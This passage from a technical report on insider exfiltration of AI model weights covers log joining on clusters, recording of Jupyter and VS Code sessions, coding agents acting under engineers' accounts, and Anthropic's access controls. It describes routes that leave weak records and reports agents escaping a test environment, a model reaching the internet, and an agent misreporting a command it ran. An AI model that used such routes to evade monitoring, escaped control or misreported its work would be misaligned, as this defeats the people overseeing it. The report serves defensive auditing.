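
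### Joining the records

The records share few fields, so joining them takes several steps. For job 884213, a reviewer could proceed as follows:

1. Take the user, node, start and end from Slurm's accounting.
2. In the kernel log of `gpu-017`, select events with `uid=10452` between those times, and keep the processes that descend from the job's `slurmstepd`. The second condition matters if she had two jobs on the node.
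3. In the storage log, select events with the same user number and the address of `gpu-017` in the same period.
4. In the login node's kernel log, find the `sbatch` program start at 09:41:07. It has her login ID and the session number, 324. The tlog recording with that session number should show Slurm's reply, "Submitted batch job 884213".

The result might look like this:

```
{"job": 884213, "user": "lin", "uid": 10452,
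 "login": {"host": "login1", "auid": 10452, "ses": 324},
 "submitted": "2026-10-07T09:41:07Z", "submit_line": "sbatch eval_m1.sh",
 "started": "2026-10-07T13:20:15Z", "ended": "2026-10-07T13:34:52Z",
 "nodes": ["gpu-017"],
 "programs": ["bash slurm_script", "python eval.py --model /models/m1"],
 "weight_file_opens": {"kernel": 3200, "storage": 400},
 "connections_outside_cluster": 0, "audit_events_lost": 0}
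```

The two counts of opened files differ because eight processes each opened all 400 files, while the storage system merges repeated reads and so logged each file once. A storage count higher than the kernel's would be more worrying, since it could mean that the node lost or suppressed events. The last field comes from the audit system's own counter, and without it the zero for outside connections would be weak evidence that there were none.

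Job numbers in the storage log would make the third step simpler and more reliable. *Distributed Lustre activity tracking* (2015) identified the need for them in changelog records, and Lustre can now add them. But Lustre can take the number from an environment variable in the user's process, which the user can change, so the reviewer should treat the job number as a convenience and rely on the user number and node address as evidence.

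The researcher started the copy to `eval2` from her shell on the login node, so it has no scheduler record. The join for this copy starts from session 324, which links the tlog recording to the `rsync` program start and the connection to 10.20.5.7. The storage log lists 400 files opened by user 10452 from the login node's address. None of these logs records the number of bytes copied, but the amount can be estimated from the timing. `rsync` normally reads one file after another, and a 5 GB file takes about five seconds at 1 GB per second. If the opens are about five seconds apart for 33 minutes, she very probably copied all 2 TB.

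The join depends on synchronised clocks, because often only the time window distinguishes two pieces of work by the same user. It also depends on personal accounts, because when an engineer works as `m1eval`, only Teleport's log contains her name. When two people hold the role at the same time, the login session that ran `sbatch` shows which of them submitted the job, so the login node's audit log needs to be kept as long as the accounting records.

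## Jupyter notebooks: practice at supercomputing centres

When a researcher works in a notebook on a compute node, Slurm records a job that lasts several hours, and the Linux audit system records the start of a Python process. Neither record contains the code she then writes. To find that code, a reviewer has to know how it travels from her browser to the process that runs it.

### How a cell runs

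A notebook is a JSON file that holds code in blocks called cells, along with notes and the results of the code. *Characterising Bugs in Jupyter Platform* (2025) describes the path of a cell:

1. The browser sends the code to the notebook server, often over a WebSocket, a web connection that stays open so that both ends can send messages at any time.
2. The server passes the code through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, to the Jupyter kernel, which runs it.
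3. The kernel returns the results to the server, which sends them on to the browser.

Jupyter's message specification defines the format of these messages. If the researcher in the running example loads the model in her notebook and tests it, the request might look like this:

```
{"header": {"msg_id": "7c1f40de", "session": "a93e2b71",
   "username": "lin", "date": "2026-10-07T09:18:30.120Z",
   "msg_type": "execute_request", "version": "5.5"},
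 "parent_header": {}, "metadata": {},
 "content": {"code": "m = load('/models/m1')\nscore(m, 'safety_bench')",
   "silent": false, "store_history": true, "user_expressions": {},
   "allow_stdin": true, "stop_on_error": true}}
```

The `code` field holds the whole cell. `session` identifies her browser's connection to the kernel and is unrelated to the session number in the audit log. The sending program fills in `username`, so a reviewer should take her identity from the account that owns the job. Jupyter signs each message with a shared key, but her account normally holds that key, so the signature doesn't prevent her from forging messages.

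The cell never passes through a terminal, so tlog doesn't record it. The command log has no entry for it either, because the cell runs in an existing Python process and starts no new program. If a rule covers the 400 weight files, Linux audit records the process opening them.

The command log does record shell commands run from a notebook cell. In the standard Python kernel, a line that begins with an exclamation mark goes to a shell, so `!rsync -a /models/m1/ eval2:/models/m1/` starts `rsync` and leaves the same record as a typed command. If an engineer copies the files with Python's own functions instead, no program starts, so the log has no record of the copy.

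Jupyter also offers a terminal in the browser, which runs a shell on the compute node. Most commands an engineer types there start programs that Linux audit can record. tlog probably doesn't record them, because SSSD replaces the shell with the recorder only at login, and the notebook server starts this shell itself. Operators should also test that audit records commands from this terminal. In *Audit user activity*, a 2023 thread on Jupyter's forum, one operator found that program-start logging worked for a shell opened directly in a container but recorded nothing from the Jupyter terminal.

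### San Diego's reverse proxy

Compute nodes usually accept no connections from outside the cluster, so a browser cannot reach them directly. Many centres use JupyterHub, which lets users log in through a web page and starts a notebook server for each of them. The San Diego Supercomputer Center decided against running it as root on a login node. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (Thomas, Kandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that JupyterHub needs access to users' home directories, and that running a service as root on a machine with thousands of accounts is too great a risk. The centre has run the Satellite service since autumn 2020.

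Users at the San Diego Supercomputer Center started notebooks from the command line, often on the login nodes, and the notebooks used unencrypted HTTP by default. Anyone who could read the traffic could steal a notebook's address and password and use them to get into the user's account. The centre first suggested encrypting the connection with a self-signed certificate or an SSH tunnel. But some firewalls closed idle tunnels after a minute or two, and users had to work out port numbers themselves, so most kept using unencrypted HTTP.

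San Diego therefore built Satellite, a reverse proxy: a web server that accepts requests from outside and forwards them to machines inside. A notebook starts as follows:

1. On the login node, the researcher runs `start-jupyter`. The script gets a token from Satellite and prints a web address that contains it.
2. The script submits a batch job.
3. When the job starts on a compute node, it starts the notebook server and sends Satellite the token and the server's port number.
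4. Satellite connects the web address to that node and port, and the researcher opens the notebook over HTTPS.
5. Satellite removes the connection after a set time, which can't exceed the longest time a job may run.

Satellite accepts token requests only from the cluster's internal network and forwards traffic only to machines on that network. Each notebook has its own subdomain, so the browser keeps each notebook's cookies separate.

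Traffic between Satellite and the compute node is still plain HTTP. Thomas and colleagues accept this because users' home directories already cross the same network unencrypted. For a company that stores model weights on its cluster, the same comparison could be a reason to encrypt both.

#### What the proxy can log

Thomas and colleagues mention no logging except a plan for "usage metrics". But Satellite uses the Apache web server, which can log the time, client address, path and size of each request. On the researcher's day, such a log would show when she opened the notebook and from which address. If she downloaded weight files through Jupyter's file browser, it would also show their names and the amount of data sent, which Linux audit would not show.

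An ordinary proxy access log would not show an engineer's notebook code, because the cells travel inside one long WebSocket connection, which the log records as a single entry. It also would not show a copy from the compute node to another cluster, because that data doesn't pass through the proxy.

The log would also identify a web address rather than a person, so a reviewer would have to check Slurm to see whose job was running on that node. Satellite can optionally receive job numbers, and logging them makes this step much more reliable.

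A portal at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ties connections to people more directly. *MIT SuperCloud Portal Workspace* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2017) describes an Apache proxy that also runs notebooks as Slurm jobs, but users first log in to the portal itself. A firewall then allows a connection only if the same user owns the process at the other end or belongs to that process's group. MIT avoided JupyterHub because it didn't want another service that could act as any user, whose code it would have to vet and keep updated. Opening the Jupyter interface took 31 web requests, so an access log would hold 31 lines before a researcher ran any code.

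San Diego has also developed a newer launcher, galyleo, which can start a notebook from a user's laptop without the user logging in to the cluster. On a cluster that allowed this, tlog on the login node would not record the notebook.

### NERSC and the work it left open

NERSC runs JupyterHub outside its supercomputers. In 2015, its staff noticed more and more users opening SSH tunnels to their own notebooks (Thomas and Cholia, *Interactive Supercomputing With Jupyter*, 2021). The centre moved the hub to a separate container service and wrote software that starts each notebook server over SSH, so the login nodes don't have to run a web service as root. Users log in with a password and a one-time code (Thomas and Cholia, *Jupyter as the Interface to High Performance Computing*). The hub must still be able to start servers for all its users, so it needs the same protection as an access gateway.

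In early 2021, about 700 people a month used Jupyter on Cori, then NERSC's main supercomputer, while about 3,000 used a command line or remote desktop. The *LBNL Superfacility Project Report* (Bard, Snavely et al., 2022) reports 2,163 Jupyter users for all of 2021, twice as many as three years earlier, and concludes that most active NERSC users were using it by then. The centre's specialized SSH server probably records no more than the start of a notebook server, because the code in the cells is sent over a web connection.

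Bard and colleagues listed auditing and logging of user activity as future work. They connected it with requests from science teams, some to let several people edit a notebook at once and others to let guests use Jupyter without NERSC accounts. In both cases, the account running the code would no longer identify the person who wrote it.

NERSC does not appear to have published a system for auditing notebooks since then. Its closest tool is an older one, Customs, which records the libraries that Python programs load (Thomas, Stephey and colleagues, 2021, *Monitoring Scientific Python Usage on a Supercomputer*). In the running example, Customs could show that the researcher loaded a library for reading weight files, but she would need that library whether she was running an evaluation or stealing the weights.

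As early as 2017, an operator asked Jupyter's developers for a way to log every cell, because users were about to work with federal data and auditors wanted to know what those users did (Elgridly, *Logging all notebook activity sent to the kernel*).

### Attacks on notebooks

Cao's *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024) is the fullest account of the dangers at supercomputing centres. Cao, of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, sorts attacks into ransomware, data exfiltration, abuse of computing time for cryptocurrency mining, and misconfigured security settings. An intruder can use a notebook's terminal, its file browser or code hidden in a shared notebook. Jupyter's own logs are little help in detecting attacks because they are designed for finding usability and performance problems.

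Cao calls the list incomplete and preliminary, and doesn't measure how often the attacks happen. The taxonomy deals mainly with outsiders who take over notebooks, so it barely covers employees who use their own. It is relevant to designs like San Diego's, where a secret web address opens the notebook. In *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy*, a talk on the same work, Cao (2024) reports reproducing an attack on Jupyter's access tokens.

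*Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025) found security problems in the programs that run notebooks, but none in the notebook files it studied. One flaw, CVE-2024-43805, let an attacker run a script in the browser of anyone who opened a malicious notebook in JupyterLab. Because the browser sends code to the kernel, such a script might be able to read weights through the victim's account, and every record of the access would be under the victim's name.

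### Ways to record a notebook

Notebook servers normally run under the user's own account, as Milligan notes. The user can therefore stop or bypass any recorder that runs inside the server or the Jupyter kernel, but she has no such control over recording at the hub, at the proxy or by the operating system.

**Server events.** JupyterHub's *Event logging and telemetry* describes a log of structured events, which is off until an administrator sets where to write it. The only events it lists are actions on notebook servers, such as starting one, so the log would show that the researcher started a server in the morning. JupyterHub 5.0 moved this log to Jupyter Events, a shared library that lets Jupyter's other server programs report events the same way.

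Several browsers or other clients can share one Jupyter kernel, which broadcasts requests and outputs so that all of them can follow the work. A recorder could connect as one more client, but this leaves two gaps. A client can mark a request as `silent`, which stops the kernel from broadcasting the output, and it can put extra code in the `user_expressions` field. A recorder that copies the original requests in full closes both gaps.

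**Kernel wrappers.** *libyt* (2025) points out that a developer can replace the function that handles requests in IPython, the standard Python kernel. This wrapper could send each cell to a log server before running it. Cao asks for a similar auditing tool as a standard part of Jupyter. However, NERSC's training slides show users how to install their own kernels, which would bypass the wrapper. An operator could forbid personal kernels, but researchers rely on them for their own software.

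**Browser extensions.** *Observing Fine-Grained Changes in Jupyter Notebooks During Development Time* (2025) presents an extension built to study how people write notebooks. It saves the source code of each cell a user runs, with the time, the notebook's name and the kernel. Participants had to activate it themselves, which suits research with volunteers but not security monitoring, because a thief would leave it off.

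Datalayer offers a server that lets AI agents run notebooks, with an optional audit log that can include each kernel execution. The log is off by default and covers only work that goes through that server, but it would help a reviewer separate an agent's cells from those the researcher ran herself under the same account.

**Network analysis.** A monitor such as Zeek can analyse WebSocket traffic only where it isn't encrypted. At San Diego this is the internal network, which Thomas and colleagues hope to encrypt. An operator can record traffic at the point where it is decrypted, as NERSC did with its SSH server. For notebooks, that point is the proxy.

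The table compares these records for the researcher's evaluation in the notebook and for a case in which she uses a Python cell to send the weights to another machine.

| Record | Evaluation | Copy from a Python cell | Can she switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JupyterHub events | Start of the server | Nothing more | No |
| Proxy access log | Page requests, one long connection | Nothing more | No, but she can avoid the proxy |
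| Message copies at the proxy | Code and results | Code, with the destination if she typed it in the cell | No, but she can avoid the proxy |
| Kernel wrapper or browser extension | Code, possibly results | The same | Yes |
| Linux audit on the compute node | 400 file opens | 400 file opens and the network address | Not without root |

Copying Jupyter messages at the proxy and running Linux audit on the machine look like the best combination, because together they record both the code an engineer submits and what the machine does. If she hides the copying in a file and runs `import helper; helper.run()`, the messages contain only that line, but the audit log still records which files were opened and the network address contacted. The operator also has to block SSH tunnels to notebook servers so that she can't avoid the proxy. Notebooks opened in the editor on her laptop may bypass it too.

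### What a recording would contain

The saved notebook file is poor evidence of what a user ran. It shows the cells as they were at the last save, and a user can run a cell, delete it and then save. The number beside each cell gives the order of its latest run, so a missing number could mean that a cell was deleted. However, running the same cell twice also leaves a gap, and a request with `store_history` set to false leaves none. Users also often run cells out of order. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (Siddik, Li and Bezemer, 2025) cites a finding that about 36% of notebooks on GitHub did not run in linear order.

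Recording every cell's code takes little space. If 300 researchers each run 200 cells a day with 500 bytes of code, the log grows by 30 MB a day. Recording the results takes far more, because they include tables, error messages and images. At an average of 50 kB per cell, they would add 3 GB a day.

Privacy is a stronger reason to leave the results out. A researcher's notebook may display training data, conversations with users or unpublished findings, and a log of all notebooks would collect these in one place, where anyone with access to the log could read them. For most investigations, the full code with the type and size of each result should be enough, since the results of an ordinary evaluation help little in tracing where the weights went. An operator could record full results for the few accounts under investigation.

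Passwords are easier to keep out of recordings in Jupyter than in tlog. When running code asks the user for input, Jupyter sends the reply on a separate channel, which a recorder can skip. An access token written directly into a cell would still be recorded.

Users should know that they are being recorded. NCSA has a written policy that its staff monitor all user interactions with its supercomputers, which it justifies on the grounds that a quarter of the security incidents there began with stolen credentials. Cao notes that NCSA can keep such data for long periods, but that researchers still have to work out how to anonymise notebook logs before centres can share them.

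## Remote editors and tunnels: Visual Studio Code

Engineers can also work on a cluster from a code editor on their own laptops. Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's free editor, can show the cluster's files, open terminals there and run notebooks. Notebook cells run this way bypass any recorder on the company's Jupyter proxy. The laptop can connect to the cluster using Remote-SSH, or it can use Remote Tunnels to connect to a relay that Microsoft runs. In the second case, the cluster also connects outward to the relay.

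### Remote-SSH and its records

Microsoft's *Remote Development using SSH* describes what happens when the researcher in the running example connects her editor to the login node:

1. The editor opens an SSH connection with her usual credentials.
2. It installs VS Code Server, a helper program, in her home directory. By default the login node downloads the program from Microsoft. If that fails, her laptop downloads it and sends it over the SSH connection.
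3. The server waits on a port of the login node, and the editor forwards this port to her laptop through SSH.
4. Her file edits, terminals and debugger then share this one connection, as do any other ports she forwards.

The SSH server logs the engineer's login as usual. VS Code Server starts within that login session, so Linux audit attaches the engineer's login ID and session number to every program VS Code Server starts, including those in the editor's terminals. But tlog may record none of these terminals, because it starts only at login and VS Code Server opens them later.

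When she opens a file in the editor, the server reads it and sends the contents to her laptop. The kernel log shows a file open but no program such as `less`. If she saved a weight file to her laptop this way, the audit rule for `/models` would record the open, but the logs would show no copy command and no SFTP entry. The amount of data sent over the SSH connection would still reveal the transfer, because a day of editing rarely transfers gigabytes and each weight file in the running example is 5 GB. Operators who allow editors should therefore log how many bytes each SSH connection carries.

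The editor can also cause false alarms. A text search may open every file in a folder, so a search that includes `/models/m1` could produce 400 weight-file opens in a few seconds. The program name and timing would distinguish this search from the 33-minute copy, but an alert that only counts opens would not.

Most VS Code extensions, the add-ons that users install, run on the cluster under the user's account, so a malicious one could read any weights the user can read. The kernel log would record the access under the user's name.

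### Remote Tunnels, a way in and a way out

With Remote Tunnels, the engineer starts VS Code's command-line program on a cluster machine. According to Microsoft's *Developing with Remote Tunnels*, the program starts the same VS Code Server, connects to a service in the company's Azure cloud, and prints a web address. She opens that address in a browser or her editor and signs in with the GitHub or Microsoft account she used on the cluster machine. The service joins the two connections, and an SSH connection inside them encrypts the traffic end to end.

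Many firewalls block connections that start outside but let machines inside start their own. Such a firewall doesn't stop Remote Tunnels, because both the cluster and the laptop connect outward.

While the tunnel is open, anyone who can sign in to the engineer's GitHub account can get a shell on the cluster under her name. They don't need her SSH key, access to the company's gateway, or the company's second factor. The tunnel also carries files out. A network log shows how much data was sent and an address that belongs to Microsoft, but not the machine at the far end. A proxy that decrypts web traffic for inspection couldn't read the SSH connection inside, which has its own encryption.

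The table compares the records for a Remote-SSH connection to the login node with those for a tunnel she starts from a batch job on a compute node.

| Record | Remote-SSH to the login node | Remote Tunnels from a batch job |
|---|---|---|
| Login on the cluster | Yes | None for the person who connects through the tunnel |
| Terminal text in tlog | At most one of the editor's terminals | None |
| Program starts in Linux audit | Yes, with her login ID | Yes, but with her user number only |
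| Opens of weight files | Yes | Yes |
| Address at the other end | Her laptop or the company's gateway | Microsoft's relay |
| Slurm accounting | None | The job and its submit line |
| Sign-in record | The company's | GitHub's or Microsoft's |

The kernel and storage records remain available in both cases, so a reviewer can still see which weight files someone opened. For a tunnel, however, another company holds the only record of who the user was.

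VS Code's tunnels require the same account at both ends, but the underlying service, Microsoft's dev tunnels, is more permissive. It can publish a machine's port as a web address, and VS Code can do this without a separate extension. According to *Security*, Microsoft's security page for the service, the port is private by default. Its owner can open it to her organisation or to anyone, with no sign-in required, or create tokens that currently last 24 hours and admit whoever holds them. Encryption for these web addresses ends at the entrance to Microsoft's service.

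A tunnel can also outlast the approval under which someone started it. Users can run one as a background service, and dev tunnels by default expire only after 30 days without activity. When a just-in-time approval ends, the operator should also end every process running under the account it covered. The operator should do the same when an engineer leaves the company, because closing her company account doesn't close her GitHub account.

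### Domain rules and tenant policies

Microsoft publishes the domains that both methods need. An operator could treat them as follows:

| Domains | Purpose | Suggested rule for the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| `*.rel.tunnels.api.visualstudio.com`, `*.devtunnels.ms` | Relay for tunnels | Block, and alert on attempts |
| `update.code.visualstudio.com`, `vscode.download.prss.microsoft.com` | Download of VS Code Server | Block; the user's laptop can supply the program |
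| `marketplace.visualstudio.com`, `*.gallerycdn.vsassets.io` | Extensions | Block, and supply approved extensions as files |
| `github.com`, `login.microsoftonline.com` | Sign-in for tunnels | Often needed for other work, so allow only through a logging proxy |

Remote-SSH works almost as well under these rules, so a company can block outgoing traffic from the cluster and still let its researchers use the editor. The same rules stop Remote Tunnels entirely.

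A list of blocked domains stops only the relays on it, so it is safer to block all outgoing traffic and permit named destinations. Some centres go further. The compute nodes of Gadi, an Australian supercomputer, have no internet connection at all, according to 21st Century Weather's *Running VSCode on a gadi compute node*. Rules that filter by name can also fail if DNS, which translates names into network addresses, is misconfigured. A firewall at the cluster's border should therefore enforce the same limits by address. Business Today reported in October 2026 that a model in training at OpenAI had reached the internet through a DNS misconfiguration in September.

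Domain rules can't distinguish a company account from a personal one, because both use the same relay. Microsoft offers two controls that can:

- **Group policies.** Microsoft's *Configure and deploy Group Policy Administrative Templates for Dev Tunnels* lists three settings. They forbid anonymous access, forbid dev tunnels altogether, or admit only users from named Microsoft Entra tenants (an Entra tenant is an organisation's account directory). They work only on Windows, so they can govern some engineers' laptops but not the Linux machines of a training cluster.
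- **Conditional access.** An organisation can let its accounts use dev tunnels only from devices it manages or from certain network addresses, as Microsoft explains. The rule applies to the company's own accounts, so it probably wouldn't stop someone who signs in with a personal GitHub account.

A company that wants to allow the relay should combine conditional access with a domain rule that opens the relay only to a few machines without access to weights. On machines that can read the weights, blocking the relay is simpler and leaves less to check.

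### How computing centres handle the editor

Computing centres began restricting VS Code mainly because it slowed down their login nodes. Vanden Heuvel (2023), in *Visual Studio Code*, told users of Euler, a Wisconsin cluster, that the centre now discouraged remote editing with VS Code and tentatively planned a ban. Virginia Tech's *Using VS Code on ARC Clusters* allows the editor on login nodes for light work but requires users to run all real computation in Slurm jobs. The University of Notre Dame's *Interactive Computing* tells users never to run VS Code Server on login nodes.

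Virginia Tech also lets a user connect the editor to a compute node while she has a job there. Her laptop connects through the login node, which only forwards the encrypted traffic. A recorder on the login node can't read that traffic, so the compute node needs its own records. On the compute node, pam_slurm_adopt can tie the connection to her job.

Several universities offer Remote Tunnels instead, partly because of multi-factor authentication (MFA). According to Arizona State University's *Troubleshooting VSCode*, users who connect the editor directly to a login node may have to confirm their identity each time they save a file, and a tunnel prevents the repeated prompts. University of Florida's *VSCode Remote Tunnels* lists "no MFA issues" among the advantages. For a company that guards model weights, avoiding the cluster's prompts is a drawback, because the tunnel moves the sign-in to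 an outside service. The account may not belong to the institution. University of Oklahoma's *VS Code* requires a GitHub account, and UNSW's *Interactive Job* says that tunnels don't support the university's own sign-on.

Ghent University keeps more control. Its users sign in with a Microsoft account and may first have to request admission and give a reason. The centre installs the command-line program itself and allows each user one tunnel per cluster, whose name combines the user's account and the cluster. An operator could therefore list the expected tunnels and investigate any others.

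The best arrangement for a weights cluster is probably an editor that runs inside a scheduled job and opens through a company-run web portal. The University of Surrey's *VS Code and HPC* describes such a setup built on Open OnDemand, a portal that many supercomputing centres use. The researcher logs in to the portal, requests hours, processor cores and memory, and opens the editor in her browser once the job starts. The portal identifies the user, Slurm records the job, and Linux audit on the compute node records programs and file opens under her user ID. The editor stops when the job's time runs out. Florida State University's *Visual Studio Code* describes running the editor on a desktop in such a portal, with internet access through a web proxy, where an operator could apply and log domain rules.

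Surrey also suggests connecting Remote-SSH to its data transfer servers, which have more computing power than the login nodes. That makes sense for a university, but on a training cluster the data transfer servers usually have the fastest connection to the outside, so engineers should not use them for general editing.

### Port forwarding and what gateways record

Disabling port forwarding in the OpenSSH server with `AllowTcpForwarding no` closes another route out, but it also breaks Remote-SSH, which needs forwarding to work. In a user's connection log in *TCP Port Forwarding for VS Code Remote SSH on Hugging Face Space*, VS Code Server starts normally and the SSH server then refuses the forwarded port. The setting also offers limited protection against theft because, as Simplified Guide points out, a user with a shell can still run other network programs.

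`AllowTcpForwarding local` is a narrower and more useful setting. It allows forwarding in the direction the editor needs and blocks the other, in which the SSH server accepts connections and passes them to the user's laptop. Teleport roles have a separate switch for each direction. HashiCorp's *Failed to set up socket for dynamic port forward*, a support article on using VS Code through Boundary, recommends `PermitOpen any`, which allows forwarding to every destination. VS Code Server runs on the machine the user logs in to, so an operator could try restricting forwarding to that machine.

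Some gateways avoid the problem by not supporting forwarding. Cloudflare's *SSH command logs* describes a gateway that records interactive shells and single commands but does not currently support port forwarding. One user reported that *VS Code Remote-SSH hangs at Waiting for port forwarding to be ready*. Engineers behind this gateway would have to work in terminals, which it records completely, or use an editor in a portal.

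Teleport does support the editor. Teleport's *Visual Studio Code* explains how to connect with Teleport's short-lived certificates but doesn't mention what Teleport records. Its other documentation suggests the following:

- **Commands without a terminal.** Teleport logs an `exec` event with the command and its exit code. Starting VS Code Server probably produces one.
- **Terminal text.** The editor's terminals send their text through the forwarded port and not through the session's own terminal, so Teleport's recording probably doesn't include it.
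- **Programs and connections.** Teleport's enhanced recording should include what the researcher runs in the editor, because VS Code Server belongs to the session. If the server keeps running after she disconnects, its later activity may fall outside the recording.
- **Files.** Teleport's `scp` event contains the path and size of a copied file, but files that she opens in the editor don't pass through `scp`. A list of them requires the file events of enhanced recording.

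Boundary has a similar limit. HashiCorp says its playback format suits interactive shells and that, for a single remote command, Boundary displays the command. An operator should connect a test editor through the company's gateway, run a few commands and compare the recording with the kernel log.

An editor can also keep a connection open for days, long after its certificate has expired. Teleport's `disconnect_expired_cert` option ends active sessions when the certificate expires. It should be on for any role that can read weights.

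### JetBrains Gateway

JetBrains, which makes the PyCharm editor, offers a comparable product called Gateway. According to JetBrains' *Remote development overview*, Gateway sets up the connection, keeps it open and starts a thin client on the laptop, while the editor's main part, the backend, runs on the cluster. The remote machine tested in *How JetBrains Gateway works* (2022) accepted only SSH connections, so Gateway can work without an outside relay. JetBrains' *Remote Development* says users can now move their Gateway settings to the company's Toolbox App, which also connects over SSH.

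The JetBrains records should resemble those of Remote-SSH, with a login, program starts under the user's login ID and file opens by the backend. In 2022, JetBrains required SFTP on the remote machine and used it to install the backend, so an SFTP log would also show the installation. JetBrains recommended at least 4 GB of memory for its backend, compared with Microsoft's 2 GB for VS Code's, which is a further reason to run the JetBrains backend in a scheduled job.

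JetBrains' editors can also work on remote files through SFTP alone, and Teleport's *JetBrains SFTP* explains the setup. With detailed logging on, the SFTP server would record every file a user opens this way and the number of bytes read. Neither Remote-SSH nor Gateway provides this record. Users would have to run their programs separately, but for engineers who mainly edit code, this is the easiest kind of editing to audit.

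### Coding agents under an engineer's account

Editors now include coding agents, language models that write code and run commands to test it. When the editor is connected to a cluster, the agent can run those commands there, under the engineer's account. Suppose that the researcher has one terminal open in VS Code and the editor's agent opens another. The processes on the login node would look roughly like this:

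```
sshd (her login)          auid=10452  ses=331
└─ VS Code Server         auid=10452  ses=331
   ├─ bash  tty=pts4      she types:    python eval.py --limit 10
   └─ bash  tty=pts5      agent runs:   rsync -a /models/m1/ eval2:/models/m1/
```

Linux audit would log both commands with the same login ID, user number and session. Only the terminal and process numbers would differ, and nothing in the log would identify `pts5` as the agent's terminal. An agent that runs as a separate program on the cluster is easier to recognise, because the log shows that program as the parent of the commands it starts.

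Microsoft's *Terminal Issues* describes an optional VS Code feature that approves certain commands automatically, so an engineer may not see an agent's command before it runs. Its default rules allow the file-search command `find`, for example, but not with options that delete files or run other programs. The rules are in the user's own settings file, so a company can't rely on them as a control.

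Giving the agent its own Linux account is the surest way to separate its activity from the engineer's. Its commands then run under a different user ID, and the file permissions on `/models` can block its access to the weights. On a gateway, a separate identity file for the agent has the same effect. Teleport also logs the requests agents make through it using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so a reviewer can see which tools an agent called.

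The agent's transcript, the record of its instructions and actions, can show why it ran a command. If the researcher told the agent to copy the weights, she is responsible for the copy even though she never typed `rsync`. If the agent followed an instruction hidden in a file it had read, she may know nothing about it. A company should send these transcripts to a log server as the agent works and compare them with the kernel log, because an agent can misreport what it did. In *Remote SSH agent terminal broken on Ubuntu 22.04 GCP host*, a user of the editor Cursor reported in 2026 that its agent sometimes claimed to have run a command that had no effect.

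According to Business Today, OpenAI now monitors all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, as well as all reinforcement learning runs on its most advanced models and all evaluations. One layer of the monitoring looks for patterns in the model's internal activity. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read a whole transcript to decide whether a person should step in.

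OpenAI tested the system on records of an earlier incident in which its agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This was an easy test, since OpenAI already knew what had happened. It also doesn't show how many false alarms the system raises in daily use. The September incident is better evidence because it happened during a live training run. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

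This kind of monitoring is meant to detect models that depart from what their developers intended. An agent that copies weights because an engineer asked it to is following instructions, so it may not trigger an alert. Even with an alert as fast as September's, the copy in the running example would have moved about 1.1 of its 2 TB in the 18 minutes before a person looked at the alert, which is a reason to limit outbound bandwidth as well.

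## Time-limited access to model weights: Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic limits outbound bandwidth and requires a second person to approve access to its model weights. OpenAI also requires approval, and its access permissions expire. Both companies have described their rules in some detail but published few results.

### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic's safety policy sorts its protections into levels, and AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) adds defences against the theft of weights. The company first applied this level in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new controls, including two-party control. An employee who needs access to model weights must:

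1. authenticate with a physical security key, a small device she has to have with her;
2. give a reason;
3. get authorization from a second person at the time of the request.

The permission then expires by itself.

Under such a rule, the researcher in the running example would touch her security key and write that she needs m1 on the second cluster for a safety benchmark. A colleague would approve the request, and she would start the copy. If the kernel log later showed that `eval2` was a machine outside the company, a reviewer could ask her why that contradicted her request. Without the written request, the reviewer would see only another `rsync`.

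The rule works best against a stolen account. An intruder who has the engineer's password but not her key fails at the first step. Anthropic makes roughly this claim when it says the rule makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights. It also says the rule leaves its security team less to monitor. If only four people have access on a Sunday night, the team can check every read of a weight file by anyone else.

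Malware on an engineer's laptop could still use the session that opens once a colleague approves her request. Anthropic partly addresses this by allowing only approved programs to run on its devices, which it says blocks "less sophisticated malware". The company doesn't state how long a permission lasts, or whether the approver also needs a key. If the approver doesn't, someone who controlled a colleague's account could use it to approve their own request.

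### Limits on outbound bandwidth

Most of the ASL-3 controls follow practices that other security-conscious companies already use. Anthropic regards one control as more unusual: limits on how fast data can leave the environments where the weights are stored. When it announced the new protections, Anthropic explained that these limits make the size of the weights an advantage for the defender. A full set of weights is much larger than code, logs or benchmark scores, so a low limit barely affects ordinary work but stretches a theft from minutes to days or weeks. Security staff or an automatic block then have time to react, even if the attacker has taken over much of the company's systems.

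In May 2025 Anthropic called these limits preliminary. It hoped to lower them over time until it would be very difficult to steal a model unnoticed, and thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. The work had already been useful, because the company had to find out which data were leaving its systems before it could limit them.

Some weights have to leave the protected environment, though. The company may need them in another data centre, or at a cloud provider that serves customers, and a limit low enough to stop a thief would make those transfers too slow. Each channel for these transfers is therefore an exception to the limit, and an insider is more likely than an outsider to know where the exceptions are. In the case of the researcher's copy to `eval2`, the limit never applies if both clusters are inside one protected environment. If each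 cluster has its own, the company needs a fast approved route between them and has to make sure that it leads nowhere else.

### Which insiders the standard covers

ASL-3 commits Anthropic to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights. The company lists the groups it means, including criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. A footnote then divides the employees into two kinds of risk:

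| Term | Definition in the 2025 policy | In scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic insider | Has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights | Yes |
| Sophisticated insider | Has persistent access to such systems, or can request time-limited access | No |

"Sophisticated" here refers to a person's permissions, not skill. Anyone who can file a request under two-party control is a sophisticated insider, including the researcher in the running example on her first day. A skilled hacker in the sales department is a basic insider. Anthropic also left out insiders whom a foreign state has recruited or coerced.

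The controls still apply to the excluded people, who are the only ones who ask for weights. But Anthropic didn't claim that the controls would stop them, and theirs is the hardest case to detect. That seems an honest description of what approval and logging can do against someone whose job is to handle weights. Anthropic said it would strengthen its protections against such insiders as it prepared for higher levels. These definitions come from version 2.2 of its policy, dated May 2025, and its commitments may have changed since then.

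#### The argument over cloud providers

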